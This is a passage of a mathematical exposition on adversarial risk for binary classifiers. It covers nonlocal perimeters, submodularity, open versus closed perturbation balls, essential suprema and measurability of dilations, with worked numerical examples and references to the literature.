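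Seen this way, minimising adversarial risk is a form of regularisation, the practice of adding a penalty for complicated solutions to the training error. The penalty here is the perimeter, weighted by the attack radius. Bungert and colleagues compare the problem to one from image processing. Suppose the supports of the two classes don't overlap, and let $\Omega$ be a region that contains the support of $P_1$ and no point of the support of $P_0$. The ordinary risk of $A$ is the mass of the points that belong to exactly one of $A$ and $\Omega$. Minimising the adversarial risk means approximating the shape $\Omega$ while keeping the perimeter small, much as some methods for cleaning up an image do. Unlike the perimeter in those methods, this one depends on the data, so a boundary through an empty part of the space adds nothing to it.

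The usual perimeter of a set equals that of its complement, because both have the same boundary. Bungert and colleagues observe that their perimeter lacks this symmetry when $P_0$ and $P_1$ differ. In the example, $[2, \infty)$ has perimeter 0.5. If we swap the classifier's labels, the positive region becomes $(-\infty, 2)$. Its outer strip $[2, 2.25)$ contains no inputs with label −1, and its inner strip $[1.75, 2)$ contains none with label +1, so its perimeter is 0. This classifier is already wrong on every input, so an adversary can't add errors. A small perimeter is therefore good only if the ordinary risk is also small.

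Asymmetry can also determine which region is preferred among those with the same ordinary risk. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) gives an example in which every interval $(\alpha, 2)$ with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 minimises the ordinary risk. In the limit of small $\epsilon$, the largest of these intervals, (−1, 2), has the smallest perimeter. The paper attributes this preference for the positive class to the imbalance between the two classes.

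When a small part of the input space has a different label from its surroundings, the decomposition gives the adversarial risk of a classifier that labels that part correctly. Let the inputs be uniform on [0, 4] again, but let the true label be +1 only on an interval of length $w$ well inside [0, 4]. A classifier that always predicts −1 has adversarial risk $w/4$. A classifier whose positive region is exactly this interval has no ordinary errors. Its outer strip has total length $2\epsilon$, and so does its inner strip if $w \ge 2\epsilon$, so its adversarial risk is $4\epsilon/4 = \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $w = 0.6$, the constant classifier has adversarial risk 0.15 and the exact one has 0.25. The exact classifier has lower adversarial risk only when $w$ exceeds $4\epsilon$.

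Zhang and colleagues use this choice, which they call "erase or retain", to prove that some excess risk is unavoidable. They consider an interval on which $\eta$ is above 1/2 in one part and below it in another. Each part has length of order $h$, and $\eta$ differs from 1/2 there by at least a multiple of $h^\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how smoothly $\eta$ varies. A classifier that is constant on the interval has excess ordinary risk of at least order $h^{\beta+1}$, the length times the difference. If a classifier takes both labels there, its vulnerable points have total length at least of the order of the attack radius. So every classifier has excess risk on each such interval of at least the smaller of these two amounts, up to a constant.

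### Unions, intersections and submodularity

Comparing regions often means combining them, so it helps to know how dilation acts on unions and intersections. Awasthi and colleagues prove the rules. For unions, dilation can come before or after:

$$\Big(\bigcup_i A_i\Big)^\epsilon = \bigcup_i A_i^\epsilon.$$

Both sides are the union of the balls around all points that belong to at least one $A_i$. For intersections only an inclusion holds:

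$$\Big(\bigcap_i A_i\Big)^\epsilon \subset \bigcap_i A_i^\epsilon.$$

If the ball around $x$ contains a point that lies in every $A_i$, then the ball meets each $A_i$, so $x$ is in every dilation. The converse can fail because the ball may meet different sets at different points. Take $A_1 = \{0\}$, $A_2 = \{1\}$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The dilations are [−0.5, 0.5] and [0.5, 1.5], which share the point 0.5. But $A_1 \cap A_2$ is empty, and so is its dilation.

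Taking complements turns these into rules for erosion, with union and intersection exchanged. The erosion of an intersection equals the intersection of the erosions, while the erosion of a union contains the union of the erosions and may be larger. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the erosions of [0, 1] and [1, 2] are the single points 0.5 and 1.5, but the erosion of their union [0, 2] is the interval [0.5, 1.5], because joining the two regions makes the inputs near the join safe.

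Dilation and erosion do not undo each other. Eroding a single point leaves the empty set, and dilating the empty set does not bring the point back. Opening (erosion, then dilation) and closing (dilation, then erosion) can therefore change a region, and we later use them to improve one.

The rules for unions and intersections imply that adversarial risk is submodular, which means that for any two regions $A$ and $D$,

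$$R^\epsilon(A \cup D) + R^\epsilon(A \cap D) \le R^\epsilon(A) + R^\epsilon(D).$$

Start with the inputs labelled −1. The dilation of $A \cup D$ is $A^\epsilon \cup D^\epsilon$, and the dilation of $A \cap D$ lies inside $A^\epsilon \cap D^\epsilon$. So

$$P_0((A \cup D)^\epsilon) + P_0((A \cap D)^\epsilon) \le P_0(A^\epsilon \cup D^\epsilon) + P_0(A^\epsilon \cap D^\epsilon) = P_0(A^\epsilon) + P_0(D^\epsilon).$$

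The last step holds for any measure, because points in both sets contribute twice to each side and points in only one set contribute once. For the inputs labelled +1, we apply the same inequality to $P_1$ and the complements $A^c$ and $D^c$. The union of the complements is $(A \cap D)^c$ and their intersection is $(A \cup D)^c$, so the two terms on the left swap. Adding the inequalities for the two classes gives the result.

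Pydi and Jog prove the inequality for one class at a time and state it in terms of capacities, which are set functions more general than measures. They call the mass of the dilation a 2-alternating capacity. Bungert and colleagues prove submodularity for the perimeter by checking the possible values of the indicator functions case by case. The two statements are equivalent because the ordinary risk satisfies the inequality with equality and so cancels from both sides.

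If two regions $A$ and $D$ both have the smallest possible risk $m$, then so do their union and intersection. Each of these has risk at least $m$, and by submodularity their risks add up to at most $2m$, so both risks equal $m$. Bungert and colleagues use this closure under unions and intersections to derive a smallest and a largest region of minimal risk.

Minimising over regions is not a convex problem, because the average of two indicator functions is usually not an indicator function. Bungert and colleagues therefore replace $\mathbf{1}_A$ with a function $u$ that takes values between 0 and 1, and the perimeter of $A$ with the integral over $t$ of the perimeters of the sets $\{u \ge t\}$. Submodularity makes the new problem convex, and if $u$ solves it, then $\{u \ge t\}$ for a suitable $t$ is a best region for the original problem.

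### Isolated points, dense sets and separate pieces

In the uniform example with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the correct region $A = [2, \infty)$ has ordinary risk 0 and adversarial risk 0.125. Changing the region on sets of length zero leaves the ordinary risk at 0.

| Positive region | $P_0(A^\epsilon)$ | $P_1((A^c)^\epsilon)$ | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[2, \infty)$ | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
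| $[2, \infty)$ and the point 1 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| $[2, \infty)$ and every rational in [0, 2) | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

Adding the point 1 doubles the risk. Every input from 0.75 to 1.25 can now reach a point with the label +1, and these inputs have probability 0.5/4 = 0.125. The risk from inputs labelled +1 is unchanged, since the negative region still contains points just below 2 and its dilation is still $(-\infty, 2.25)$. With all the rationals in [0, 2) added, the ball around every input labelled −1 contains a point of $A$, so every input in that class counts as an error. A supremum that ignores sets of length zero would give 0.125 in all three rows. The next section discusses the choice between this supremum and the ordinary one.

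Even if no trained model would produce an isolated point, replacing it with a short interval hardly changes the result. If $A$ consists of $[2, \infty)$ and the interval (0.99, 1.01), the ordinary risk is 0.005 and the adversarial risk is 0.255. As the interval shrinks, the ordinary risk tends to 0 while the adversarial risk tends to 0.25. Random test inputs would rarely land in so small an interval, but an adversary can move about an eighth of all inputs into it.

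True isolated points can occur even with a continuous score. If a zero score means −1, only the negative region can contain them, because the positive region is an open subset of the line. For example, if $f(x) = |x-3|$ near 3, then 3 is the only point there labeled −1, and the adversary can move any input from 2.75 to 3.25 onto it.

Because the risk is submodular, adding two neighbouring points raises it by less than the sum of their separate increases. Adding the point 1 to $[2, \infty)$ raises the risk by 0.125, and so does adding 1.4 instead. Adding both raises it by only 0.225, because the inputs from 1.15 to 1.25 can reach either point but count only once.

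The four points 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are enough to make every input labelled −1 count as an error. Their balls cover [0, 2] at this radius, so the adversarial risk is 0.5625, the same as with all the rationals. The risks differ at smaller radii. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the region with the four points has adversarial risk 0.025, while the region with the rationals has 0.5025, because every input labelled −1 is still within $\epsilon$ of a rational.

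The number of connected pieces has no such direct effect. If we add the interval [0.25, 1.75] to $[2, \infty)$, the region has two pieces and an adversarial risk of 0.5625. Adding the four points instead makes five pieces, and adding the rationals makes infinitely many, but the adversarial risk stays the same. The ordinary risk is 0.375 with the interval and 0 with the points or the rationals. Pieces far to the left of 0 add no risk, however many there are, because no inputs lie within $\epsilon$ of them.

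Each piece contributes to the perimeter through the strip around it. If two pieces are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, no ball meets both, so their outer strips are disjoint and their perimeters add up. If they are closer, the strips can share inputs, as the strips around 1 and 1.4 do, and the perimeter of the union can be smaller than the sum. For open balls, when the support of $P_0$ is the whole space, *Nonlocal perimeters and variations* (2025) shows that a set decomposes into parts for this perimeter exactly when it is $2\epsilon$-decomposable.

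## Choosing open balls, closed balls or an essential supremum

So far, the adversary could move an input by any distance up to and including $\epsilon$. If we forbid moves of exactly $\epsilon$, the perturbation balls become open. García Trillos and colleagues call the difference heuristically subtle but warn that the two models can be quite different mathematically. The choice doesn't affect the risk of any region when the data has a density, but it can change the smallest possible risk from 1/2 to 0 when the data has point masses.

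### Three ways to enlarge a region

The distance from a point $x$ to a nonempty region $A$ is

$$d(x, A) = \inf_{a \in A} \|x - a\|,$$

where the infimum of a set of numbers is the largest number that no member falls below. The distance from −2 to (0, 1] is 2, for example, although no point of (0, 1] is exactly 2 away from −2. Three versions of the dilation appear in the literature:

$$A^{<\epsilon} = \bigcup_{a \in A} \{x : \|x-a\| < \epsilon\}, \qquad A^{\epsilon} = \bigcup_{a \in A} B_\epsilon(a), \qquad A^{\le\epsilon} = \{x : d(x,A) \le \epsilon\}.$$

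The first uses open balls, the second closed balls, and the third only the distance to the region.

Bungert and colleagues prove that the open-ball dilation of $A$ contains exactly the points with $d(x, A) < \epsilon$. If some point of $A$ is less than $\epsilon$ away from $x$, the infimum $d(x, A)$ is also less than $\epsilon$. Conversely, if every point of $A$ is at least $\epsilon$ away, the infimum is at least $\epsilon$.

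The three dilations are nested:

$$A^{<\epsilon} \subset A^{\epsilon} \subset A^{\le\epsilon}.$$

The first inclusion holds because an open ball lies inside the closed ball of the same radius. The second holds because the infimum is at most $\epsilon$ whenever some point of $A$ is at distance at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. Pydi and Jog use $A = (0, 1]$ to show that both inclusions can be strict. Its dilations are $(-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)$, $(-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$ and $[-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$.

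The dilations differ only at points at distance exactly $\epsilon$ from $A$. The open-ball dilation excludes all of these points, and the distance-based dilation includes all of them. The closed-ball dilation includes such a point only if $A$ contains a point nearest to it. In the example, it includes $1+\epsilon$ because the nearest point, 1, is in $A$, but it excludes $-\epsilon$ because 0 is not in $A$.

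The distance-based dilation is always closed, and Pydi and Jog describe it as a simple fix for the measurability problems that closed balls can cause. But it can give the adversary more than its budget of $\epsilon$. For $A = (0, 1)$ the dilation is $[-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$ (Pydi and Jog print $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$ by mistake). An input at $-\epsilon$ with label −1 would count as an error because it lies in this interval, although every point of $A$ is more than $\epsilon$ away and no permitted move reaches $A$.

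The excess is arbitrarily small, since an adversary with any budget above $\epsilon$ could make the move. In general,

$$A^{<\epsilon} = \bigcup_{r < \epsilon} A^{r}, \qquad A^{\le\epsilon} = \bigcap_{r > \epsilon} A^{r}.$$

For a fixed region, the closed-ball risk tends to the open-ball risk at $\epsilon$ as the radius $r$ rises towards $\epsilon$, and to the distance-based risk as $r$ falls towards $\epsilon$. The three risks can therefore differ only at a radius where $R^r(A)$ jumps. This function never decreases as $r$ grows, and it stays between 0 and 1, so it has at most $n$ jumps of size $1/n$ or more for every positive integer $n$, and hence at most countably many jumps in total. At every other radius, the choice of dilation does not affect the risk of that region.

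### Where the loss jumps up and where it jumps down

As a function of $x$, the loss is the indicator of the dilation of $A$ for label −1 and of the dilation of $A^c$ for label +1. It is therefore lower semicontinuous when that dilation is open and upper semicontinuous when it is closed.

| Adversary's range | Region $A$ | Loss for label −1 | Loss for label +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open balls | Any | Lower semicontinuous | Lower semicontinuous |
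| Closed balls | Closed | Upper semicontinuous | Lower semicontinuous |
| Closed balls | Open | Lower semicontinuous | Upper semicontinuous |
| Distance at most $\epsilon$ | Any | Upper semicontinuous | Upper semicontinuous |

With open balls, the dilation of any set is open because it is a union of open balls. A successful attack on an input $x$ therefore uses less than the full budget, and the adversary can reach the same target from every input sufficiently close to $x$.

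With closed balls, the dilation $A^\epsilon$ of an open set $A$ is still open. It is the union of the shifted sets $A + v$ over all vectors $v$ of length at most $\epsilon$, and each of these is open.

If $A$ is closed, then so is its dilation $A^\epsilon$. The proof needs compactness, specifically that every bounded sequence in $\mathbb{R}^d$ has a convergent subsequence. Suppose the points $x_n$ lie in $A^\epsilon$ and converge to $x$. For each $n$, choose $a_n$ in $A$ with $\|x_n - a_n\| \le \epsilon$. The sequence $a_n$ is bounded, so some subsequence converges to a point $a$, which is in $A$ because $A$ is closed. Since the norm is continuous, $\|x - a\| \le \epsilon$, so $x$ is in $A^\epsilon$. The same argument shows that $A$ contains a point nearest to any given $x$, and therefore that $A^\epsilon = A^{\le\epsilon}$.

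If $A$ is neither open nor closed, the closed-ball loss may be neither upper nor lower semicontinuous. For example, the dilation of $(0, 1]$ is $(-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$, whose indicator is not upper semicontinuous at $-\epsilon$ and not lower semicontinuous at $1+\epsilon$.

The compactness argument fails in infinite-dimensional spaces. For example, in the space of square-summable sequences with the Euclidean norm, let $e_n$ be the sequence with 1 in position $n$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $A$ consist of the points $(1 + \tfrac1n)e_n$. These points are all more than 1 apart, so $A$ is closed. The distance from the origin to $A$ is 1, but no point of $A$ is that close, so the origin is not in the closed-ball dilation $A^1$. The points $\tfrac1n e_n$ are in $A^1$ and converge to the origin, so $A^1$ is not closed. García Trillos and colleagues exclude such spaces by assuming that every bounded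 sequence of inputs has a convergent subsequence.

A classifier with a continuous score $f$ belongs to one of the two closed-ball rows of the table, depending on how it labels a score of zero. If the label is −1, then $A = \{f > 0\}$ is open; if it is +1, then $A = \{f \ge 0\}$ is closed, and upper and lower semicontinuity are swapped.

### The margin formula

A supremum of zeros and ones is always attained, so a loss of 1 means that the ball, open or closed, contains a wrongly labelled point. (Pydi and Jog prove it by taking the limit of a sequence of points in $A$, which works only if the limit is also in $A$. With only the values 0 and 1, the argument needs no limit.)

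Complications arise when we express the loss through the score. With zero meaning −1, an input with label +1 has loss 1 if $f(x') \le 0$ somewhere in its ball. It is tempting to write this as

$$\text{loss for label } {+1} \;=\; \mathbf{1}\Big[\inf_{x'} f(x') \le 0\Big],$$

with the infimum over the ball. This is the margin formula, since for an input with label +1 the score measures by what margin the classifier is right. The formula can fail if the infimum is 0 and no point of the ball has the score 0.

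For example, let $f(x) = x$ and $\epsilon = 1$, and consider the point $x = 1$. Every score in the open ball $(0, 2)$ is positive, so the loss is 0. But the infimum of $f$ over the ball is 0, so the formula gives 1. If instead $f(x) = |x - 1|$, the infimum over the same ball is also 0, but the score equals 0 at $x = 1$, so the loss is 1. With open balls, the infimum alone therefore doesn't always determine the loss.

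Closed balls solve this problem for continuous scores, because a continuous function on a closed ball in $\mathbb{R}^d$ attains its minimum. They can fail for discontinuous scores. For example, if $f(x) = |x|$ for $x \neq 0$ and $f(0) = 1$, the infimum over the closed ball $[-1, 1]$ is 0, but $f$ is positive at every point in it.

For label −1 the loss is 1 if $f(x') > 0$ somewhere in the ball. This is equivalent to $\sup f > 0$ for any ball and any score, because a supremum can exceed 0 only if some value does. If a zero score means +1 instead, the condition $\inf f < 0$ is always correct for label +1, but the condition $\sup f \ge 0$ for label −1 requires that $f$ attain its supremum.

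### When the choice changes the risk

Suppose half of all inputs equal −1 and have label −1, and the other half equal +1 and have label +1. Let $\epsilon = 1$. The open balls around the two inputs, (−2, 0) and (0, 2), do not overlap. The closed balls, [−2, 0] and [0, 2], share the point 0, and whichever label 0 gets is wrong for one of the inputs. If the classifier predicts +1 exactly on $A = (0, \infty)$, its adversarial risk is 0 with open balls and 1/2 with closed balls.

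| Adversary's range | Loss at −1 | Loss at +1 | Risk of $(0, \infty)$ | Smallest risk of any region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open balls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed balls | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Distance at most $\epsilon$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the input −1 is at distance 1 from $(0, \infty)$ and so counts as an error, although no move of length 1 takes it to a positive number. A constant classifier avoids this and has risk 1/2.

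The difference disappears once the radius changes slightly. For any $\epsilon$ below 1, the region $(0, \infty)$ has risk 0 in all three versions. For any $\epsilon$ above 1, it has risk 1 in all three, and the smallest risk any region can have is 1/2.

Zero adversarial risk requires the supports of the two classes to be at least $2\epsilon$ apart. With open balls this separation is also sufficient, because we can label every point less than $\epsilon$ from the support of $P_1$ as +1 and every other point as −1, and then no input from either class can reach the wrong region. With closed balls a gap of exactly $2\epsilon$ may not be enough, as the example with two point masses shows.

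On a training set, the smallest risk depends on the choice only if two examples with different labels are exactly $2\epsilon$ apart. Such ties can occur between digital images, because their colour values are multiples of 1/255, so every $\ell_\infty$ distance between two images is also a multiple of 1/255. If two images are exactly 16/255 apart, their closed balls of the common radius 8/255 meet, but their open balls do not. If the altered image must also be a digital image, an open ball of radius 8/255 allows only shifts of up to 7/255.

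The difference between open and closed balls is more extreme for strings of bits when distance is the number of positions in which two strings differ. The open ball of radius 1 around a string contains only the string itself, so an adversary limited to it can do nothing. The closed ball of the same radius lets the adversary flip any one bit.

Open and closed balls can give different results in $\mathbb{R}^d$ even when the distribution has no point masses. Suppose the inputs with label −1 are uniformly distributed on a circle of radius 1 in the plane, and the classifier gives the label +1 to the centre but to no other point within reach. The adversary can move all of these inputs to the centre if the balls of radius 1 are closed, but none of them if the balls are open. No single point of the circle has positive mass, but the distribution has no density because the circle has zero area.

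### Why the versions agree for densities

If $P_0$ and $P_1$ have densities, all three risks are equal for every measurable region and every norm. Pydi and Jog derive this from a lemma about the set on which the dilations can disagree,

$$E = A^{\le\epsilon} \setminus A^{<\epsilon} = \{x : d(x, A) = \epsilon\}.$$

The lemma states that $E$ is porous, meaning that every sufficiently small ball contains a smaller ball that is disjoint from $E$ and whose radius is at least a fixed positive fraction of the larger ball's radius.

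Take a point $e$ of $E$ and a radius $r \le \epsilon$. Because $d(e, A) = \epsilon$, there is a point $a$ in $A$ with $\|e - a\| < \epsilon + r/4$. Move from $e$ towards $a$ by a distance of $r/2$, and call the new point $x'$. Every point $y$ within $r/4$ of $x'$ satisfies

$$\|y - a\| \le \|y - x'\| + \|x' - a\| < \frac r4 + \Big(\epsilon + \frac r4 - \frac r2\Big) = \epsilon.$$

So the distance from $y$ to $A$ is less than $\epsilon$, which means $y$ is not in $E$. It also lies within $3r/4$ of $e$. The ball of radius $r$ around $e$ therefore contains a ball of radius $r/4$ that is disjoint from $E$.

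The definition also covers balls of radius $r$ whose centre is not in $E$. If the ball of radius $r/4$ around such a centre misses $E$, we can use that ball. Otherwise, it contains a point of $E$. The ball of radius $3r/4$ around that point lies inside the original ball, and applying the construction to it gives a ball of radius $3r/16$ that misses $E$.

A porous set in $\mathbb{R}^d$ has zero volume. By the Lebesgue density theorem, a set of positive volume fills almost all of any sufficiently small ball around almost every one of its points. But $E$ leaves out at least a fraction $4^{-d}$ of every small ball around each of its points. This fraction does not depend on the ball's radius, so $E$ has zero volume.

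Since $P_0$ has a density, it gives $E$ no mass, so all three dilations of $A$ have the same mass under $P_0$. Applying the argument to $A^c$ and $P_1$ completes the proof. In the example with inputs uniform on [0, 4], the adversarial risk of $[2.4, \infty)$ is therefore 0.1625 under all three definitions. The definitions may still give different losses at individual inputs, but the set of such inputs has probability zero.

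The choice can therefore depend on convenience when the data have a density, but for point masses it can change the answer. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* and Morris and colleagues use open balls to simplify measurability, since every open-ball dilation is a Borel set, while a closed-ball dilation of a Borel set need not be one. Closed balls match the usual experimental rule that an attack may shift a pixel by up to and including a stated amount, and they make the margin formula valid for a continuous score with either sign convention.

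### Ignoring null sets with an essential supremum

All three dilations are sensitive to isolated points. An essential supremum avoids this by ignoring null sets of a chosen reference measure $\nu$. The essential supremum of a function over a ball is the smallest number that the function exceeds only on a $\nu$-null part of the ball. For the indicator of a set, it is 1 if the part of the set inside the ball has positive $\nu$-measure, and 0 otherwise.

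With $U_\epsilon(x)$ for the open ball, the risk becomes

$$R^\epsilon_\nu(A) = P_0\big(\{x : \nu(A \cap U_\epsilon(x)) > 0\}\big) + P_1\big(\{x : \nu(A^c \cap U_\epsilon(x)) > 0\}\big).$$

Two regions that differ only on a $\nu$-null set have the same dilations in this formula. If $\nu$ is length, adding single points or the rationals to a region therefore does not change the risk, but adding an interval can, however short it is.

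One objection to the essential supremum is that an adversary doesn't choose points at random. If it knows of a single bad point, it can aim for it, so the ordinary supremum can describe a much stronger attack, as Bungert and colleagues observe. For a continuous score, the difference is limited. If a zero score means −1, then $A$ is open, and any ball that meets $A$ does so in a set of positive volume. With volume as the reference measure, the loss for label −1 is therefore unchanged. For label +1, the loss can differ only where the part of the ball classified as −1 has zero volume, as near an isolated zero of the score.

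The choice of $\nu$ matters more. The data distribution $P$ may seem the natural reference measure, but with this choice the adversary can't use the space between the data. Bungert and colleagues show this with the two point masses at −1 and +1, for $\epsilon$ between 1 and 2. The open balls of radius $\epsilon$ around the two inputs both contain 0, so under the ordinary supremum every region has risk at least 1/2. But neither ball contains the other input. The only part of each ball with positive $P$-measure is the input at its centre, and so

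$$R^\epsilon_P(A) = \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}_A(-1) + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}_{A^c}(1).$$

This is the ordinary risk, which does not depend on $\epsilon$, and it equals 0 for the region $(0, \infty)$. Likewise, on any training set whose examples are all at least $\epsilon$ apart, the essential adversarial risk of every classifier equals its ordinary training error.

Morris and colleagues study a finite-sample version of the problem with a similar restriction. They define both the positive region and its complement as sets of sample points, so the adversary can move a sample point only to another sample point. If the sample were the two points −1 and +1, the smallest risk would again be 0 for $\epsilon$ between 1 and 2. Their convergence theorem excludes such sparse samples. It requires $\epsilon^{-Cd}$ points, up to a constant factor, with $C$ between 3/2 and 3. It also assumes that both class densities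 are bounded away from zero on a bounded domain. For $C = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the required sample is on the order of 10,000 points in two dimensions and $10^{20}$ in ten.

### A reference measure that works

Bungert and colleagues place three conditions on $\nu$.

1. Every $\nu$-null set is also a null set of the data distribution $P$.
2. The support of $\nu$ contains every point at distance less than $\epsilon$ from the support of $P$.
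3. The measure $\nu$ is locally doubling: at $\nu$-almost every point, the ratio of the measure of a ball of radius $2r$ to that of a ball of radius $r$ stays bounded as $r$ shrinks to 0.

Length violates the first condition if the data have point masses. Suppose the masses are again at −1 and +1, $\epsilon = 1$, and the point 1 is removed from the region $(0, \infty)$. The classifier then mislabels the input at 1 even without an attack, so its ordinary risk is 1/2. But the removed point has length zero, so removing it does not change the essential supremum, and the essential adversarial risk is 0. Adversarial risk should be at least as large as ordinary risk, because the adversary may leave the input unchanged.

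The second condition rules out $P$ itself in the example with $\epsilon$ between 1 and 2, because the support of $P$ contains only the two inputs. Points farther than $\epsilon$ from the support need not be covered, since no attack reaches them. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) gives the same observation as a reason why best classifiers may not be unique, because the objective does not depend on a classifier's values at those points.

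The doubling condition is a technical assumption that guarantees that, at almost every point, the averages of a function over shrinking balls around the point tend to the function's value there. Bungert and colleagues use this in their proof that a best region exists.

In $\mathbb{R}^d$, one can take $\nu = P + \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a normal distribution that covers the whole space. This choice satisfies all three conditions if $P$ is locally doubling. Distributions on a finite set of points are locally doubling and, according to Bungert and colleagues, so are all distributions with a density. For the two point masses and $\epsilon = 1.5$, the interval (−0.5, 0.5) lies in both balls and has positive $\nu$-measure. A classifier must therefore assign at least one of the two labels to a part of the interval with positive $\nu$-measure, and the smallest risk is again 1/2.

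Another way to ignore null sets keeps the ordinary supremum but assigns to $A$ the lowest adversarial risk among all regions that differ from $A$ only on a $\nu$-null set. This gives the correct smallest risk for any $\nu$, because minimising this quantity over $A$ is the same as minimising the ordinary adversarial risk over all regions. Even with $\nu = P$, the smallest risk for the two point masses is then 1/2.

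Under the three conditions, the two approaches agree because we can repair any region by changing it on a $\nu$-null set. For each input in the support of $P$ whose open ball is positive except for a $\nu$-null part, we make the whole ball positive. We do the same for negative balls and leave the rest of the space unchanged.

These instructions never conflict. If a positive and a negative ball shared a point, they would share a small ball around it, because both are open. By the second condition this small ball has positive $\nu$-measure, so it couldn't be both almost entirely positive and almost entirely negative. The changed points form a null set, because countably many of the balls cover the union of all of them and each ball contains only a null set of changed points. In the repaired region, the ordinary and the essential supremum agree for every input in the support of $P$.

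In the uniform example with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the initial set consists of $[2, \infty)$ and all the rationals in $[0, 2)$. The ball around each input from 0 to 1.75 is negative except at rational points, and these balls together cover $(-0.25, 2)$. The repair removes every rational from this interval, which leaves $[2, \infty)$ and lowers the adversarial risk from 0.5625 to 0.125.

The repair can fail for closed balls, as Bungert and colleagues point out, because two closed balls may touch at a single point. With the two point masses and $\epsilon = 1$, the balls [−2, 0] and [0, 2] share only 0, which is a null set of $P + \gamma$. For the region $(0, \infty)$, the essential loss is 0 at both inputs. But 0 must have one of the two labels, so the ordinary closed-ball risk is at least 1/2 however we change the region on a null set. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ have densities, the repaired region has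 the same risk with closed balls as with open ones, by the porous-set lemma.

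## Checking that the expectation exists

The formula $R^\epsilon(A) = P_0(A^\epsilon) + P_1((A^c)^\epsilon)$ is defined only if both dilations are measurable. The class measures $P_0$ and $P_1$ are defined on Borel sets, but the closed-ball dilation of a Borel region need not be Borel. When it isn't, the adversarial 0-1 loss is still 0 or 1 at every input, but its expectation is undefined unless we extend the measures, restrict the regions or change the balls.

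### A Borel region whose dilation is not Borel

On the real line, the problem never occurs for $\epsilon > 0$. The open-ball dilation of any set $A$ is open, so it consists of countably many disjoint open intervals. Using closed balls instead adds at most the endpoints of these intervals. The closed-ball dilation is therefore an open set plus countably many points, so it is Borel even if $A$ is not.

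In three dimensions, Pydi and Jog construct a counterexample from a projection. The projection of a set $S$ in the plane onto the first axis is the set $S_1$ of first coordinates of its points. Projection preserves unions but not intersections. For example, the sets {(0, 0)} and {(0, 1)} are disjoint, but both project to {0}. Building a Borel set can take infinitely many intersections, and some Borel sets in the plane have projections that are not Borel.

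Let $S$ be such a set inside the square $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]^2$. Bend the square into half of a cylinder of radius $\epsilon$ by sending

$$(x_1, x_2) \;\mapsto\; \Big(x_1,\, x_2,\, \sqrt{\epsilon^2 - x_2^2}\Big),$$

and let $A$ be the image of $S$. Bending is continuous and so is its inverse, so $A$ is a Borel set. Every point of the half-cylinder is at Euclidean distance exactly $\epsilon$ from the cylinder's axis, and the only axis point that close to it has the same first coordinate. The closed ball around the axis point $(t, 0, 0)$ therefore meets $A$ exactly when $t$ is in $S_1$. So the part of $A^\epsilon$ on the axis is a copy of $S_1$. If $A^\epsilon$ were Borel, this part would be Borel too, which contradicts the choice of $S$.

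Pydi and Jog credit the idea to a 2014 paper by Luiro, Parviainen and Saksman. Like Awasthi and colleagues, they also cite Erdős and Stone, who showed in 1970 that the sum of two Borel sets (all sums of a point of one and a point of the other) need not be Borel. A dilation is the sum of $A$ and a closed ball, but the general result doesn't settle the question for dilations, because a ball is a very simple set. On the real line, adding a closed ball to a set always gives a Borel set.

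### Open balls, open regions and closed regions

The problem disappears with open balls, whose dilations are always open, and with the distance-based dilation, which is always closed. Pydi (2022) points out in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning* that neither version gives the ordinary risk at $\epsilon = 0$. An open ball of radius 0 is empty, so every region would have risk 0. The distance-based version replaces $A$ and $A^c$ by their closures (the sets together with their boundaries). In the example with inputs uniform on [0, 4], the region made of $[2, \infty)$ and every rational in [0, 2) has ordinary risk 0, but the distance-based version gives it risk 0.5 at $\epsilon = 0$. This matters little when the radius is fixed and positive.

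We can also keep closed balls and consider only open regions $A$, or only closed ones. In $\mathbb{R}^d$, dilating by a closed ball keeps open sets open and closed sets closed, so the dilations of $A$ and $A^c$ are both Borel.

The argument extends to some regions that are neither open nor closed. The dilation of a union is the union of the dilations, so $A^\epsilon$ is Borel if $A$ is a countable union of closed sets. The risk therefore exists whenever both $A$ and $A^c$ have this form. Every region we can build from finitely many open and closed sets meets this condition, such as $[0, 1)$ or a disc with half of its edge. The set of points in $\mathbb{R}^3$ with three rational coordinates does not. It is a countable union of single points, but its complement is not a countable union of closed sets.

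The price of allowing only open or closed regions is that there may be no best one. Take closed balls with $\epsilon = 1$ on the line, and put positive mass on each of the following inputs:

- label +1 at 0, and label −1 at $2 + \tfrac1n$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$;
- label −1 at 10, and label +1 at $12 + \tfrac1n$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$

The balls around the inputs in the first line cover $[-1, 1]$ for label +1 and $(1, 4]$ for label −1. In the second line they cover $[9, 11]$ for label −1 and $(11, 14]$ for label +1. These four intervals are pairwise disjoint, so the region $[-1, 1] \cup (11, 14]$ has adversarial risk 0. Any region with risk 0 contains 1 but no point just above it, so it isn't open. It also contains every point just above 11 but not 11 itself, so it isn't closed. Open regions can still have risk arbitrarily close to 0. For example, $(-1-\delta, 1+\delta) \cup (11, 15)$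 with a small $\delta > 0$ causes errors only at the inputs $2 + \tfrac1n$ with $\tfrac1n < \delta$.

According to a result for general losses that Pydi and Jog also cite, the risk exists if the loss is bounded above and upper semicontinuous in the input. For the 0-1 loss, upper semicontinuity requires $A$ to be closed for label −1 and $A^c$ to be closed for label +1. In $\mathbb{R}^d$, only the empty set and the whole space satisfy both requirements, so the result covers only constant classifiers.

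### Borel regions and completed measures

To allow every Borel region with closed balls, we can extend the measures. The completion of a measure $\nu$ also assigns a mass to a set $S$ when there are Borel sets $B$ and $B'$ with

$$B \subset S \subset B', \qquad \nu(B' \setminus B) = 0.$$

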